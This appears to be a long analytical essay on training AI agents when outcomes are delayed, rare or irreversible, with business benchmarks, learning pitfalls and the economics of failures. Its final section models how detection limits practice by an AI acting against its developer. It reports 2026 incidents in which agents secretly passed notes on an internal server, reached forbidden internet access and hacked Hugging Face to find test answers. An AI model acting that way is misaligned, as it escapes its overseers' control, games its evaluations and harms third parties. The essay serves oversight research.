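A simple rule also beat every model in a test with a longer horizon. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had 16 models run a simulated software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million. The company pays for advertising and research immediately, but the revenue they bring in arrives weeks later, and the models can't see how satisfied their customers are. Only three models finished with more than $1 million, even counting just the best of three runs. Claude Fable 5 did best among the models with $12.6 million, but a fixed rule made $15.8 million. The newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, weren't in the test.

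The rule had an advantage that no manager has, because Chen and colleagues tried many versions of it in the simulator and reported the best one. Each model had to run the company without practising first. Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Delay isn't the only obstacle, because no model that Chen and colleagues tested on a 50-day version made a profit.

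CEO-Bench also shows how hard it is to choose when to measure results. Its score is the cash in the bank on day 500. In its most profitable run, GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers left by day 420, so it ended with a large bank balance but no income from customers. A score taken on a fixed date gives an agent no incentive to make decisions that benefit the company only after that date.

Running vending machines is a simpler business, but models still fall short of what their testers think is possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports that Andon Labs, which tests AI agents in business, estimates that a strong strategy would earn about $63,000 a year in its simulated vending business. In a version where three models ran competing machines, Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).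 Competition may explain part of that gap. In *AutoVend* (2026), which simulates a network of machines and charges for every restocking visit, four of five agents did worse than a rule for managing stock.

Andon Labs has also put an agent called Luna in charge of a real shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, where it chooses the products and sets the prices, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). When the shop opened in April 2026, the agent predicted a profit within three months. The founders called this unlikely in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a report from September that the shop was still losing money.

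The store's poor results are hard to trace to particular decisions. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, puts the rent at $7,500 a month and the agent's estimate of break-even earnings at about $500 a day. Rent is therefore about $250 a day, half the break-even figure, and the company signed the lease, not the agent. The agent's record of its own decisions also has gaps. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that when the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, it had lost track of the staff rule it had written.

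The founders plan to replace the model whenever a better one comes out. That makes sense for the shop, but if profits then improve, nobody will know whether to credit the new model, the season or the accumulated experience. In an earlier project by Andon Labs and Anthropic, a vending business improved after the companies introduced a newer model, revised instructions, extra tools and new roles all at once. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) notes that this made it impossible to isolate the effect of any one change.

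### How managers learn the wrong lesson

People have long struggled to trace results back to decisions. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, call it superstitious learning when people are convinced they have learned something but have linked their actions to the wrong results. In very good times, almost anything a company does is followed by success, so it commits to whatever it happened to do early on. When times are very bad, whatever it tries is followed by failure, so it keeps replacing its methods without finding out whether any of them was good.

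RL offers some protection against this when it compares attempts within a group, because a boom that lifts every attempt equally gives none of them extra credit. A company that acts once per quarter has no such group of attempts to compare.

Levitt and March also warn that frequent small changes alter the situation before anyone has understood it, so the company tends to drift at random instead of improving. Waiting longer makes each result easier to interpret but leaves fewer results to learn from. A developer with a 90-day signal must likewise choose between updating often on incomplete results and waiting for complete ones, which allows only four updates a year.

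Experience may even make managers worse at rare decisions. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, a study of mergers between US banks, found that the more highly managers rated the success of their previous acquisitions, the worse the next one turned out. Overconfidence could explain this, or managers who think they have done well may go on to attempt harder mergers. The study argues that a merger's success is hard to judge objectively, so managers may be wrong about how well a merger went as well as why.

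Delay also biases learning when costs come before benefits. Hogarth and colleagues describe the "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid anything that once hurt them and so never discover that they were wrong about it. A manager who drops a new process after a bad first month won't see what it would have achieved by the sixth. An AI trained on monthly profit could likewise learn to avoid research, staff training and maintenance.

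### Early indicators

One remedy is to train on an early indicator, a measurement that is available sooner and predicts the final result. A wholesaler might track the share of each order that it delivers, because restaurants that get everything they ordered tend to come back. The score would then arrive the next day instead of the next quarter.

This assumes that a decision which improves the indicator also improves the final result, which is a stronger condition than the indicator predicting the result. In past records, full deliveries may coincide with high profits because well-run wholesalers achieve both. But an agent trained to make full deliveries could do so by buying emergency produce at 2.5 times the normal price, which would raise the indicator while the company ran out of cash.

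Bansal and colleagues saw an indicator fail in this way. Before training on whole quarters, they trained a model on a single decision, how many onions to reorder, and scored each order immediately. The scores rose on the training business, but profit over 90 days fell. The quick score did not account for onions sharing trucks, storage and cash with every other product. An early version of the system ordered so much that the warehouse refused up to 306 cases in one quarter.

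A company can check an indicator against past decisions whose final results it already knows. But this check covers only the kinds of decisions made so far, and training will push the agent towards new ones. To find out whether the indicator still works for those, the company has to wait for their final results.

### Learned estimates of future value

Researchers in RL often use a second model to estimate how much profit a business will make from its present position onwards. Once the estimate exists, each decision can earn a score almost immediately:

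score = profit this week + estimated future profit afterwards − estimated future profit before

Suppose a wholesaler expects to earn $50,000 over the rest of the year. Its agent saves $300 this week by sending a restaurant an incomplete order. The estimate of future earnings drops to $49,000, because restaurants that receive incomplete orders usually buy less later. The decision's score is 300 + 49,000 − 50,000 = −$700, so the agent learns that the saving was a mistake weeks before the restaurant cuts its orders.

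If the weekly scores for a whole quarter are added together, every estimate except the first and the last cancels out:

total score = actual profit + final estimate − first estimate

Errors in the mid-quarter estimates therefore shift credit between weeks without changing the total. If the trainer waits until the end of the quarter to update the policy, credit is better placed and training depends only on the final estimate. Updating every week saves time but makes training depend on every weekly estimate, and the policy will learn to seek out positions that the second model overrates, just as it learns to exploit a reward model.

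The final estimate would also stop an agent from running down its customer base before the last day. SMB Bench includes such an estimate in its score, deducting the sales that the business can expect to lose over the next 28 days because of missed deliveries. The simulator can calculate this loss because it contains the rule for how each customer reacts, whereas a real company would have to estimate it from experience.

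With this remedy, data from a thousand companies can partly make up for a slow result. The second model can learn from all their completed quarters at once, and the policy can then update every week using its estimates. This assumes that those quarters include situations similar to those the new policy will reach. If none of the companies had ever missed a delivery, for example, the model couldn't reliably estimate how missing one would affect results.

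### Experiments inside a company

Controlled experiments directly test whether a decision caused a result. A chain with 1,000 shops could choose half at random to hold an extra day's stock, then compare the two halves after six weeks. Because the choice is random, a boom or a bad harvest affects both halves alike. Gemini 4 Argon applied the same principle when it compared two protected customers with four unprotected ones, though nobody had assigned the customers at random and six are normally too few.

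Such an experiment assumes that what happens in one group doesn't affect the other. In CEO-Bench, a bad reputation spreads between groups of customers, so poor service for half the customers would eventually reduce demand from the rest, and the comparison would understate the damage. Shared cash can also link the groups, because buying extra stock for some shops can leave less money for the others.

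Randomisation also doesn't make results arrive sooner. If customers take three weeks to react to poor service, a one-week experiment will accurately show no effect so far. A company can get a faster answer by combining the experiment with an early indicator, preferably one that moved with the final result in earlier experiments.

All these remedies work best for decisions that a company makes often and in many places, such as how much stock to hold, what to charge or when to call a customer. A large retailer may have data from thousands of completed quarters across its stores to estimate the value of keeping shelves full. A bank considering its second merger has only one earlier case, can't test a merger on a randomly chosen half of its business, and may not yet know whether the first one succeeded.

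## Rare and irreversible results: what failed attempts cost

Unlike the bank with its single merger, a developer who trains an agent on very hard tasks may have thousands of results, nearly all failures. With a pass-or-fail score, the model learns very little from those failures. If the tasks take place outside a computer, somebody also bears the losses from them.

### What a model learns when nearly every attempt fails

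Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 1% of the time and the developer collects 64 attempts for each update. The chance that all 64 fail is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. When that happens, the model learns nothing from the batch, as with the 16 wrong answers in mathematics.

In another 34% of batches, exactly one attempt succeeds. DeepSeek-AI's formula gives that attempt an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13, so the one success has as much weight as the 63 failures combined. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows mathematically that updates from a single success are noisy, because there is no other success to average it with. If the agent took a pointless step in that attempt, training reinforces that step too.

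Information theory limits how much a pass-or-fail result can teach. The unit is the bit, which is the information in one toss of a fair coin. If the chance of success is p, the average information in one result, in bits, is

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a 1% success rate, a success provides 6.6 bits of information and a failure provides 0.014 bits. Because 99 in 100 results are failures, the average is 0.08 bits per result.

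| Chance of success | Batches of 64 with no success | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of one success | Average information per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | Almost none | 5 | 1 bit |
| 10% | 0.1% | 29 | 0.47 bits |
| 1% | 53% | 299 | 0.08 bits |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 | 0.01 bits |

A firm that launches one product a quarter would need about 75 years to make 299 attempts.

A model gets far more information from each token of ordinary text training than from each attempt at a task it rarely completes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model gains about 3 bits from each token by the end of text training. At that rate, one token would carry about as much information as 37 attempts at a task with a 1% success rate.

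RL nevertheless works well in practice, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) offers a speculative explanation. Most of what a model learns from text helps it predict words and has little to do with any particular task, whereas everything it learns from a task's results concerns success at that task. This would explain why RL can produce strong gains in as few as ten updates. But according to the essay, RL still requires a model that already succeeds reasonably often. Developers try to ensure this by first training the model on examples of similar work, and Tom Reed complains that no such examples exist for tasks like closing a funding round.

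*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run that got stuck in this way. A model with 14 billion parameters practised repairing software bugs, but only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. By step 146 the training was stable, but the model had gained no new ability to fix bugs. The rarity of successes was one cause, but the run also used only about 280 tasks, and the score couldn't show which of roughly ten commands had mattered.

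*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found that, across saved versions of its models, performance had a correlation of −0.86 with the share of problems on which every attempt failed. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a weaker model will fail more often whatever the reason for its weakness.

### When a failed attempt can earn partial credit

A score finer than pass-or-fail can rank attempts that all fail. The essay *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* shows how much progress a pass-or-fail score can hide. In it, 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, each got three attempts at reproducing a published experiment in which two programs debate which digit an image shows. One program argues for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing pixels. A small neural network that sees only six pixels then picks the winner.

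The author graded every attempt against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed as a whole until GPT-5, and by GPT-5.6 all three attempts succeeded. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, although the ability seemed to appear suddenly when attempts were judged as a whole.

The author concludes that a task may look uncheckable only because the attempts are too poor to rank. The results fit this claim for the earliest models. From GPT-3.5 onwards, though, the list separated better attempts from worse ones, so anyone who knew what a correct program should contain could produce a usable score.

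The evidence is also limited to one task, and three attempts give little information about any one model. A model that succeeds 30% of the time will fail all three attempts about a third of the time.

Partial credit can also reward useless work. Some programs written by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly correct but lacked a minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two debaters cooperate. Such a program could meet most of the requirements and still ruin the experiment.

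Partial credit is available when someone can score parts of the work separately and getting more parts right brings the agent closer to success. A numerical measure of the result can serve the same purpose. If ten companies all lose money, a model can still learn from the difference between a $1 million loss and a $10 million loss. Partial credit isn't available when a nearly correct attempt produces the same result as a hopeless one. For example, a lock with a six-digit code stays closed whether a thief gets five digits right or none.

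Some training methods try to give partial credit by scoring each step. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested such methods on a puzzle where a small model must find a path through a network. Ten branches of ten points each lead out from the centre, and only one reaches the target. The methods score a step by continuing from it several times and counting the successes. None of the continuations succeeded, so every step scored zero.

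When a stronger model did the scoring, many steps earned non-zero scores, but the weaker model still learned nothing useful. All the methods worked on a smaller puzzle that the model already solved about 20% of the time.

The model eventually solved the hard puzzle when its training mixed the original networks with easier ones that had five branches of five points each. But when the easier networks had two branches, it learned only to try two branches, and when they had very short branches, it learned to look up the answer without searching. An easier task helps only if it requires the skill the hard one needs. Running a small shop might prepare an agent to run a large company, but a developer can't be sure before the agent tries the larger job.

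Developers can also use hints to help a model past the point where it fails. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a formula for how much hints can help. If they raise each attempt's chance of success from 1% to 10% in half of a batch of 64, the chance of at least one success in the batch rises from 47% to about 98%. This requires a person or another model that knows enough to give the hints.

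*When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses a stronger model's help when every attempt at a task fails. The stronger model picks a point in one failed attempt and writes three short continuations from there. The model in training then tries to finish the task three times from the end of each continuation, and training reinforces the continuations that sometimes led to success. On a fixed set of programming tasks that the model had initially failed, ordinary RL raised the success rate to 8.1% and this method raised it to 18.9%.

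For programming tasks, the method restores a saved copy of the computer's state, and a real company has no such copy to restore.

### When one failure ends the series

A failed attempt in a computer game has almost no consequences. *Trial without Error* (2017) points out that researchers don't care if an agent dies millions of times while it masters an Atari game. Real-world failures have more serious consequences, and some prevent any further attempts.

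The risk of irreversible failure can change which strategy is best. For example, a cautious strategy might earn a company $2 million every year, while a risky one earns $3 million in a good year but has a 10% chance each year of bankrupting the company, which then earns nothing. Over one year, the risky strategy earns more on average, at $2.7 million. Over 20 years, it earns an average total of about $24 million, compared with $40 million for the cautious one, because only 12% of the companies that use it survive.

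A developer who scores each year separately will therefore train the model towards the worse strategy. Scoring all 20 years together would correct this, but the developer would have to wait 20 years or rely on an estimate of future profit. Running many companies would also reveal the risk, but most of them would go bankrupt, and the developer would have to be able to absorb the losses.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) explain in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* why the usual mathematical guarantees for learning algorithms don't cover such cases. Under these guarantees, the average harm from mistakes per decision shrinks towards zero. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 decisions and 1,000 in its first million. Its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, which looks like steady progress.

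Now suppose that each mistake has a 1% chance of causing irreparable harm. The chance of avoiding such harm is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, over the first 10,000 decisions, and about 0.004% over the first million. The agent must avoid this harm every time, so the chances multiply, and good average performance isn't enough.

The agent also can't learn these chances from its own results, because it sees only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. Plaut and colleagues therefore let it ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often and still end up nearly as safe as the mentor. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible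 Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), applies the same idea to agents whose actions permanently change their surroundings. The agent asks for help only in unfamiliar situations.

However, the mentor has to know what is safe, so this approach still depends on the human judgement that outcome signals were supposed to replace. A surgeon can mentor an AI surgeon, but nobody has the experience to mentor an AI through a kind of decision that no one has made before.

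*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that, without a mentor, an agent that explores enough to be sure of eventually acting optimally will get itself destroyed or incapacitated if its world contains fatal traps. A more cautious agent may stop exploring because of the risk, but then it never finds out what it has missed.

### Options that a learner abandons too early

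Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, illustrates the effect with a cat that avoids cold stoves as well as hot ones. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, explain why the error lasts. A manager who overrates an option keeps choosing it and discovers her mistake, but she avoids an option she underrates, so she gets no chance to correct herself.

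A learner can underestimate an option even if it keeps trying it after poor results. In an example from *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024), an option's true average payoff is 0, with a standard deviation of 1. The learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the first two results averaged above zero, but only once more otherwise. Across many such learners, the mean of their final averages is −0.14, and 59% of them end up with a negative average.

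The bias arises because learners run more trials after good early results than after bad ones. If the first two results average +1, ten more bring the expected average down to 0.17. If they average −1, one more brings the expected average up only to −0.67. This happens even though each learner records every result accurately and calculates the average correctly. Noisier results make the bias larger. With a standard deviation of 5, the final average is −0.71.

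When successes are rare, a run of early failures can lead a company to abandon research that is profitable on average. Suppose each project costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of returning $10 million, for an average profit of $1 million. A company that gives up after five failures in a row has a 33% chance of giving up before its first success.

RL can do the same thing gradually. It makes the model try a low-scoring action less often, so the model gathers less evidence about that action. Pooling results from many companies gives a developer some protection, since 500 projects would almost certainly include a success. But if those projects all happened during a recession and did badly, the shared model might stop the research at every company at once.

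Denrell and March note that slower or less precise learning reduces the bias, because the learner goes back to options that once did badly. Such learning also keeps the learner with bad options for longer, which makes it a risky remedy when one of them could bankrupt the company.

### Direct feedback and safe feedback

A trainer who can't risk certain failures may accept a less informative signal. Charlie Griffin discusses this choice in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a 2026 note for colleagues on the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The note gives his own view, not the institute's, and he says little of it is new.

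Griffin describes a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is. Giving a new drug to patients is a direct test, but a patient may die. Testing it on cells in a dish endangers nobody but may not predict what it does in a person. He gives three ways of training an AI to be economically productive:

- Maximise the value of a virtual trading wallet. This puts no money at risk, but it also leaves out whatever the simulated market gets wrong.
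- Maximise the value of a real trading wallet. The results are real, and so are the losses.
- Maximise the valuation of a company by any legal means. This is closest to the economic ability that the developer wants, and it carries the greatest financial and legal risk.

A developer can move through these stages gradually and learn something at each one. Griffin thinks an irresponsible company might get several bits of feedback even at the last stage. If the only feedback is pass or fail, a company with a 1% chance of success provides about 0.08 bits, so getting 3 bits would take about 37 such companies. A valuation can carry more information than a pass or fail.

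Griffin's main claim is that this trade-off is much harsher for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, than for capabilities research, which tries to make them more capable. Capabilities ideas are hard to judge by reading them, but good ones eventually improve benchmark results or profit. This test may be slow and successes rare, but it is fairly safe to run. He adds that this applies only to getting the feedback, and that the more capable AI could still be dangerous.

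The direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superintelligent AI that may be misaligned and see whether a catastrophe follows, but a catastrophe may leave no researchers to learn from the result. Safer signals, such as human evaluators' opinions of the research, may reward work that is persuasive but wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that this can happen even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it, and that people could also combine correct findings into an overconfident safety assessment.

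One commenter on Griffin's note objects that AI progress has been rapid but continuous, with smaller gaps between one model and the next. If so, researchers could reduce the risk of each step by testing each method on a model only slightly weaker than the one they are about to deploy. But these tests would miss any dangerous behaviour that appears only once a model is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Griffin lists continuity as a point on which people may disagree.

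Another commenter says that people also find alignment difficult without a measurable goal, though they may be a little better than AI at judging intermediate progress. That weakens the comparison between human and AI researchers, but it doesn't make working without a test any safer. Someone else adds that the officials and executives who must approve a system may be unable to understand the full safety argument. They could ask a different expert to check each part, but this commenter wouldn't risk the world on that.

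Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* offers a stronger reply, although it wasn't written in response to Griffin. Carlsmith argues that much alignment research consists of ordinary experiments, and that people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He expects more difficulty with conceptual work, which people check mainly by thinking about it, and hopes that automated experiments will help there too. On this view, some alignment research already has safe and fairly direct feedback, but it is uncertain how much those experiments reveal about systems far more capable than the ones they test.

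### Simulators and historical records

When direct feedback is impractical, developers need a substitute, such as a simulator. An agent in a simulator can fail as often as necessary and restart from any saved point, which keeps RL practical. But the agent encounters only the consequences that the builders thought to include. In SMB Bench, for example, its builders wrote the rules for how customers react to missed deliveries.

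*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 language models playing customers with 451 real people across 165 tasks. The simulated customers were too cooperative and showed little of the frustration and ambiguity of real ones, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also gave more positive feedback, so an agent trained on them could learn that careless service earns good scores.

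Business simulators have a similar gap. The co-founder of Andon Labs told PYMNTS that models behave very differently in real life (*AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*). According to IntuitionLabs, leading models earned thousands of dollars in Andon Labs' original vending simulation, while the human baseline earned $844. A real office shop run by Claude lost money at first, though the comparison is rough because the models weren't the same.

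Builders can improve a simulator after such disappointments. Andon Labs drew on its real deployments for the second version of the simulation, which, according to Epoch AI, includes dishonest suppliers and late deliveries. But the surprises had to happen in real deployments first, and somebody had to recognise that they were worth adding.

Historical records contain real consequences, including those of disasters nobody would repeat for training. Developers can use these records to score any forecast, but they can score a decision only if someone actually made it. The records also include few examples of the rarest failures, and none from companies that kept no records or destroyed them.

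Testing many strategies on old records and picking the best also tends to select lucky ones. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that trying even a fairly small number of strategies can produce a high simulated score. Alpha Architect (2018) summarises a study of 215 strategies that investment banks had developed and promoted. Their performance fell by a median of 73% between the test on past data and the live period. The banks had an incentive to promote the strategies with the best past results, so some decline was inevitable.

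### Near misses and small trials

A near miss shows some of the events that can lead to a disaster, without the harm. Near misses are also more common than disasters. If one dangerous event in 100 ends in disaster, a developer can collect about 100 times as many near misses as disasters.

In *Trial without Error*, a human overseer watches an AI play games and blocks catastrophic moves just before they happen. In Pong, for example, letting the paddle go near the bottom of the screen counts as a catastrophe. The overseer doesn't need to be good at the game, but must recognize when a catastrophe is imminent. The method suits dangers that someone can still avert at the last moment. It suits a ruinous ten-year contract less well, because the company may see nothing wrong until years after signing.

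A near miss also doesn't show how likely the disaster was. Plaut and colleagues accept that an agent may sometimes detect near misses, but they think it is unrealistic to expect the agent to observe the exact probability of disaster. An agent may even draw the wrong conclusion from escaping harm, as Grok 4.7 did in the wholesale simulation when customers were slow to react to missed deliveries.

Rewarding an agent for fewer near misses can lead to more accidents. If a delivery company records hard braking as a near miss and penalises drivers for it, they may brake too gently when a child runs into the road. Recorded near misses would then fall while accidents rose.

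Small trials involve real people and real consequences but limit the possible loss. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how one machine in Anthropic's office led to AI-run shops and cafes within a year. Andon Labs' co-founder said that six months after the installation, the machine was doing so well that it had become a bit boring.

That success didn't carry over reliably. When Andon Labs and Anthropic put a similar machine in the newsroom of *The Wall Street Journal*, people quickly manipulated it, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). The full-sized shop in San Francisco was still losing money months after it opened. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) shows that the early trials were unusual. The company had placed its seven machines in the offices of AI companies and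 similar firms, whose staff are not typical customers, and its own staff would help with ordering and restocking for a fee.

Even a trial with typical customers can miss a rare failure. An agent with a 1% chance of disaster on each attempt has about a 5% chance of completing 299 attempts without one. So 299 safe attempts give reasonable confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. At a rate just below 1%, the company could still expect nearly 100 disasters in its next 10,000 attempts.

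### Who pays for the failures

Training AI on real-world results is practical only if developers can collect those results at a tolerable cost, but a cost may be tolerable only because somebody else pays it. Andon Labs' founders, however, are paying for their own experiment with an AI-run store. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that the founders put up $100,000 and signed a three-year lease. At the reported rent of $7,500 a month, the lease alone comes to $270,000, which is a good reason not to repeat the experiment in a hundred shops.

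Other developers leave their users to bear most of the losses from failed attempts. When a coding assistant makes a bad suggestion, the programmer loses a few seconds and the developer gains a training example. Users may even pay a subscription while they supply this feedback. They can leave if the service wastes too much of their time, so the developer has a reason to limit the failures they notice. That incentive does much less to protect outsiders, such as people whose personal data leaks through a flaw in the finished program.

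A developer will make more attempts if it doesn't pay for all the damage they cause. Suppose each attempt causes $1,000 of damage on average, and the nth result is worth $100,000/n to the developer, so the first is worth $100,000 and the second $50,000. A developer that pays for all the damage will stop after 100 attempts, because the next result would be worth less than $1,000. If it pays for only a tenth of the damage, it will continue to 1,000 attempts.

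After 100 attempts, the results are worth about $519,000 and the damage is $100,000, for a net gain of about $419,000. After 1,000 attempts, the results are worth about $749,000 and the damage is $1 million, for a net loss of about $251,000. The developer still gains, because it bears only $100,000 of the damage. It also gets more feedback and a better-trained model than its careful competitor.

The consequences of failure are therefore less likely to stop a careless developer than a responsible one, as Griffin's remark about an irresponsible company implies. Bankruptcy weakens this deterrent further. If a subsidiary with $1 million in assets causes $100 million of damage, its victims will recover at most $1 million unless it is insured or a court makes the parent company pay.

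Making developers liable for all the damage would bring the number of attempts in the example back down to 100. But liability works only when victims can trace the harm to the developer, and when the developer or its insurer has enough money to compensate them. No company could pay for the damage from a global catastrophe, and there might be no courts left to enforce liability.

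## Detection: when a failed attempt changes the next one

When people notice a harmful attempt, such as a fraud or a break-in, they repair the weakness, punish whoever was responsible or shut the system down. A repair makes what the actor learned about the old weakness out of date, punishment may stop the actor from trying again, and a shutdown ends the attempts. A company can usually try again after a failed product launch, because nobody is trying to stop it. Rival traders also adapt to a strategy that works, but they leave the trader free to try another.

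Detection would therefore be an obstacle for an AI that had to learn dangerous skills by practising them, though not for a pricing agent. How much it hinders learning depends on how often people notice an attempt and how they respond.

### How many attempts pass unnoticed

If people have a chance d of noticing each attempt, the chance that n attempts all pass unnoticed is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If each attempt has a detection chance d of 5%, 50 attempts all go unnoticed about 8% of the time. The first detection comes on average at attempt 1 ÷ d, or the 20th, but in just over half of cases it comes by the 14th.

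| Chance of detection per attempt | First detection, on average | 50 attempts all unnoticed | 300 attempts all unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 5th attempt | 0.001% | Practically never |
| 5% | 20th | 8% | 1 in 5 million |
| 1% | 100th | 61% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000th | 95% | 74% |

An agent with a 1% success rate needs about 300 attempts to be reasonably sure of one success. If people notice 5% of attempts, it has almost no chance of making that many in secret.

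An actor might still succeed before anyone detects it. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a 5% chance of alerting somebody and a 94% chance of neither. The chance that success comes first is 1 ÷ (1 + 5), or about 17%, which is far too high if a single success would be catastrophic. Detection is therefore better at preventing an actor from becoming skilled than at preventing one lucky success.

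The actor also learns little about its risk of being noticed from attempts that go unnoticed. Even if people notice 15% of attempts, 19 in a row will go unnoticed about 5% of the time.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that the risk stays constant and that people respond as soon as they notice something.

Attempts aren't detected independently if the monitoring system has a blind spot that covers all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system can't detect a certain kind of attempt at all, and a 50% chance that it catches 10% of them. The average risk per attempt is still 5%, but the chance that 50 attempts all go unnoticed is about 50%, compared with 8% if detections were independent. Dependence can also hurt the actor, because investigators who find one attempt may search old records and find the others.

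The risk of being noticed may fall as the actor improves. If it starts at 5% and halves after every ten attempts, the chance of making 50 unnoticed attempts rises to 37%, and the chance of never being noticed is almost as high. The risk may instead rise as traces accumulate and people become suspicious. If it starts at 1% and grows by one percentage point per attempt, the chance of making 20 unnoticed attempts is 10%, compared with 36% at a constant 5% risk.

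A slow response gives the actor more practice. If it makes ten attempts a day and people respond a week after the first detection, it gets an average of 90 attempts before the response, compared with 20 if they respond immediately. People may also notice a warning sign without understanding it, or fix the wrong thing.

### Three kinds of learner

A developer that openly trains an agent on lawful results has no reason to fear detection. When a user notices a fault in a coding assistant, the developer gets a useful correction. Customers may leave and regulators may object, but nobody is trying to prevent the next attempt. The developer's main obstacles are delay, noise and the damage failures cause.

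A human criminal who commits many small frauds or intrusions also learns from real outcomes, such as whether the money arrives. Victims who notice may tighten their own checks without warning anyone else, and the police may never connect a series of small losses. If victims notice 5% of attempts but only a tenth of those cases lead to a response that reaches the criminal, each attempt carries a 0.5% risk of such a response. The criminal then has a 78% chance of making 50 attempts without one. Even when a victim tightens its checks, the criminal keeps what they have learned about victims in general. But small frauds are limited practice for a large one, because a large fraud attracts a different kind of investigation.

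AI could help criminals make many more attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's own agents unintentionally attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and warns that other people may use similar abilities deliberately. In its technical report, OpenAI predicts that attackers will refine groups of cooperating agents for this purpose. This forecast doesn't establish that criminals have already learned to carry out such attacks.

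An AI acting against its developer's wishes doesn't automatically learn from what it does. The result of an attempt changes the model only if it enters training. Otherwise, a new copy can use the result only if the copy finds it in notes or some other memory. If 50 copies each make one attempt and nothing from those attempts reaches training or a shared record, the fiftieth copy will be no more skilled than the first, even though every attempt risked detection.

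The developer has some control over both routes. It chooses which attempts to train on, and it can delete notes if it knows where they are. It can also read records of the agent's actions and return to an earlier version of the model, whereas the police have no complete log of a criminal's career and can't erase his memory. But if the developer's checker mistakes a harmful attempt for a success, the developer will train the model to repeat it.

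### How long detection took in 2026

Three incidents in 2026 show how long people take to notice harmful attempts and respond. In each, agents overstepped their limits while working on an assigned task, so the incidents are better evidence about detection than about how often an AI would turn against its developer.

| Incident | Harmful activity | Who noticed, and when | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
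| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | OpenAI stopped the test on 20 July and all use of the main model by 25 July |
| Access to the Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September; the agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September |
| UK AI Security Institute tests | 25–28 July | The institute's security team, 28 July | The institute stopped all the runs within an hour |

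The warnings before the Hugging Face attack began in May. Agents in training had started leaving notes for one another on an internal server meant to supply software packages. OpenAI says one of its teams saw some of this activity, along with forbidden internet access, in late May. On 27 June, an automatic alert led staff to agents using the server as a message board during a test of hacking ability. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

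The agents' activity crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. On 8 July, agents were back on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, mostly to look for answers to their test.

Hugging Face detected the break-in with monitoring software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. The company didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and its investigators connected the two cases the next day.

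OpenAI's staff noticed related activity at least three times before the attack, so the failure lay mainly in how they responded. They repaired the server but let the same kind of test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour independently, but OpenAI asked them to examine only 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The account of the earlier warnings therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own investigation.

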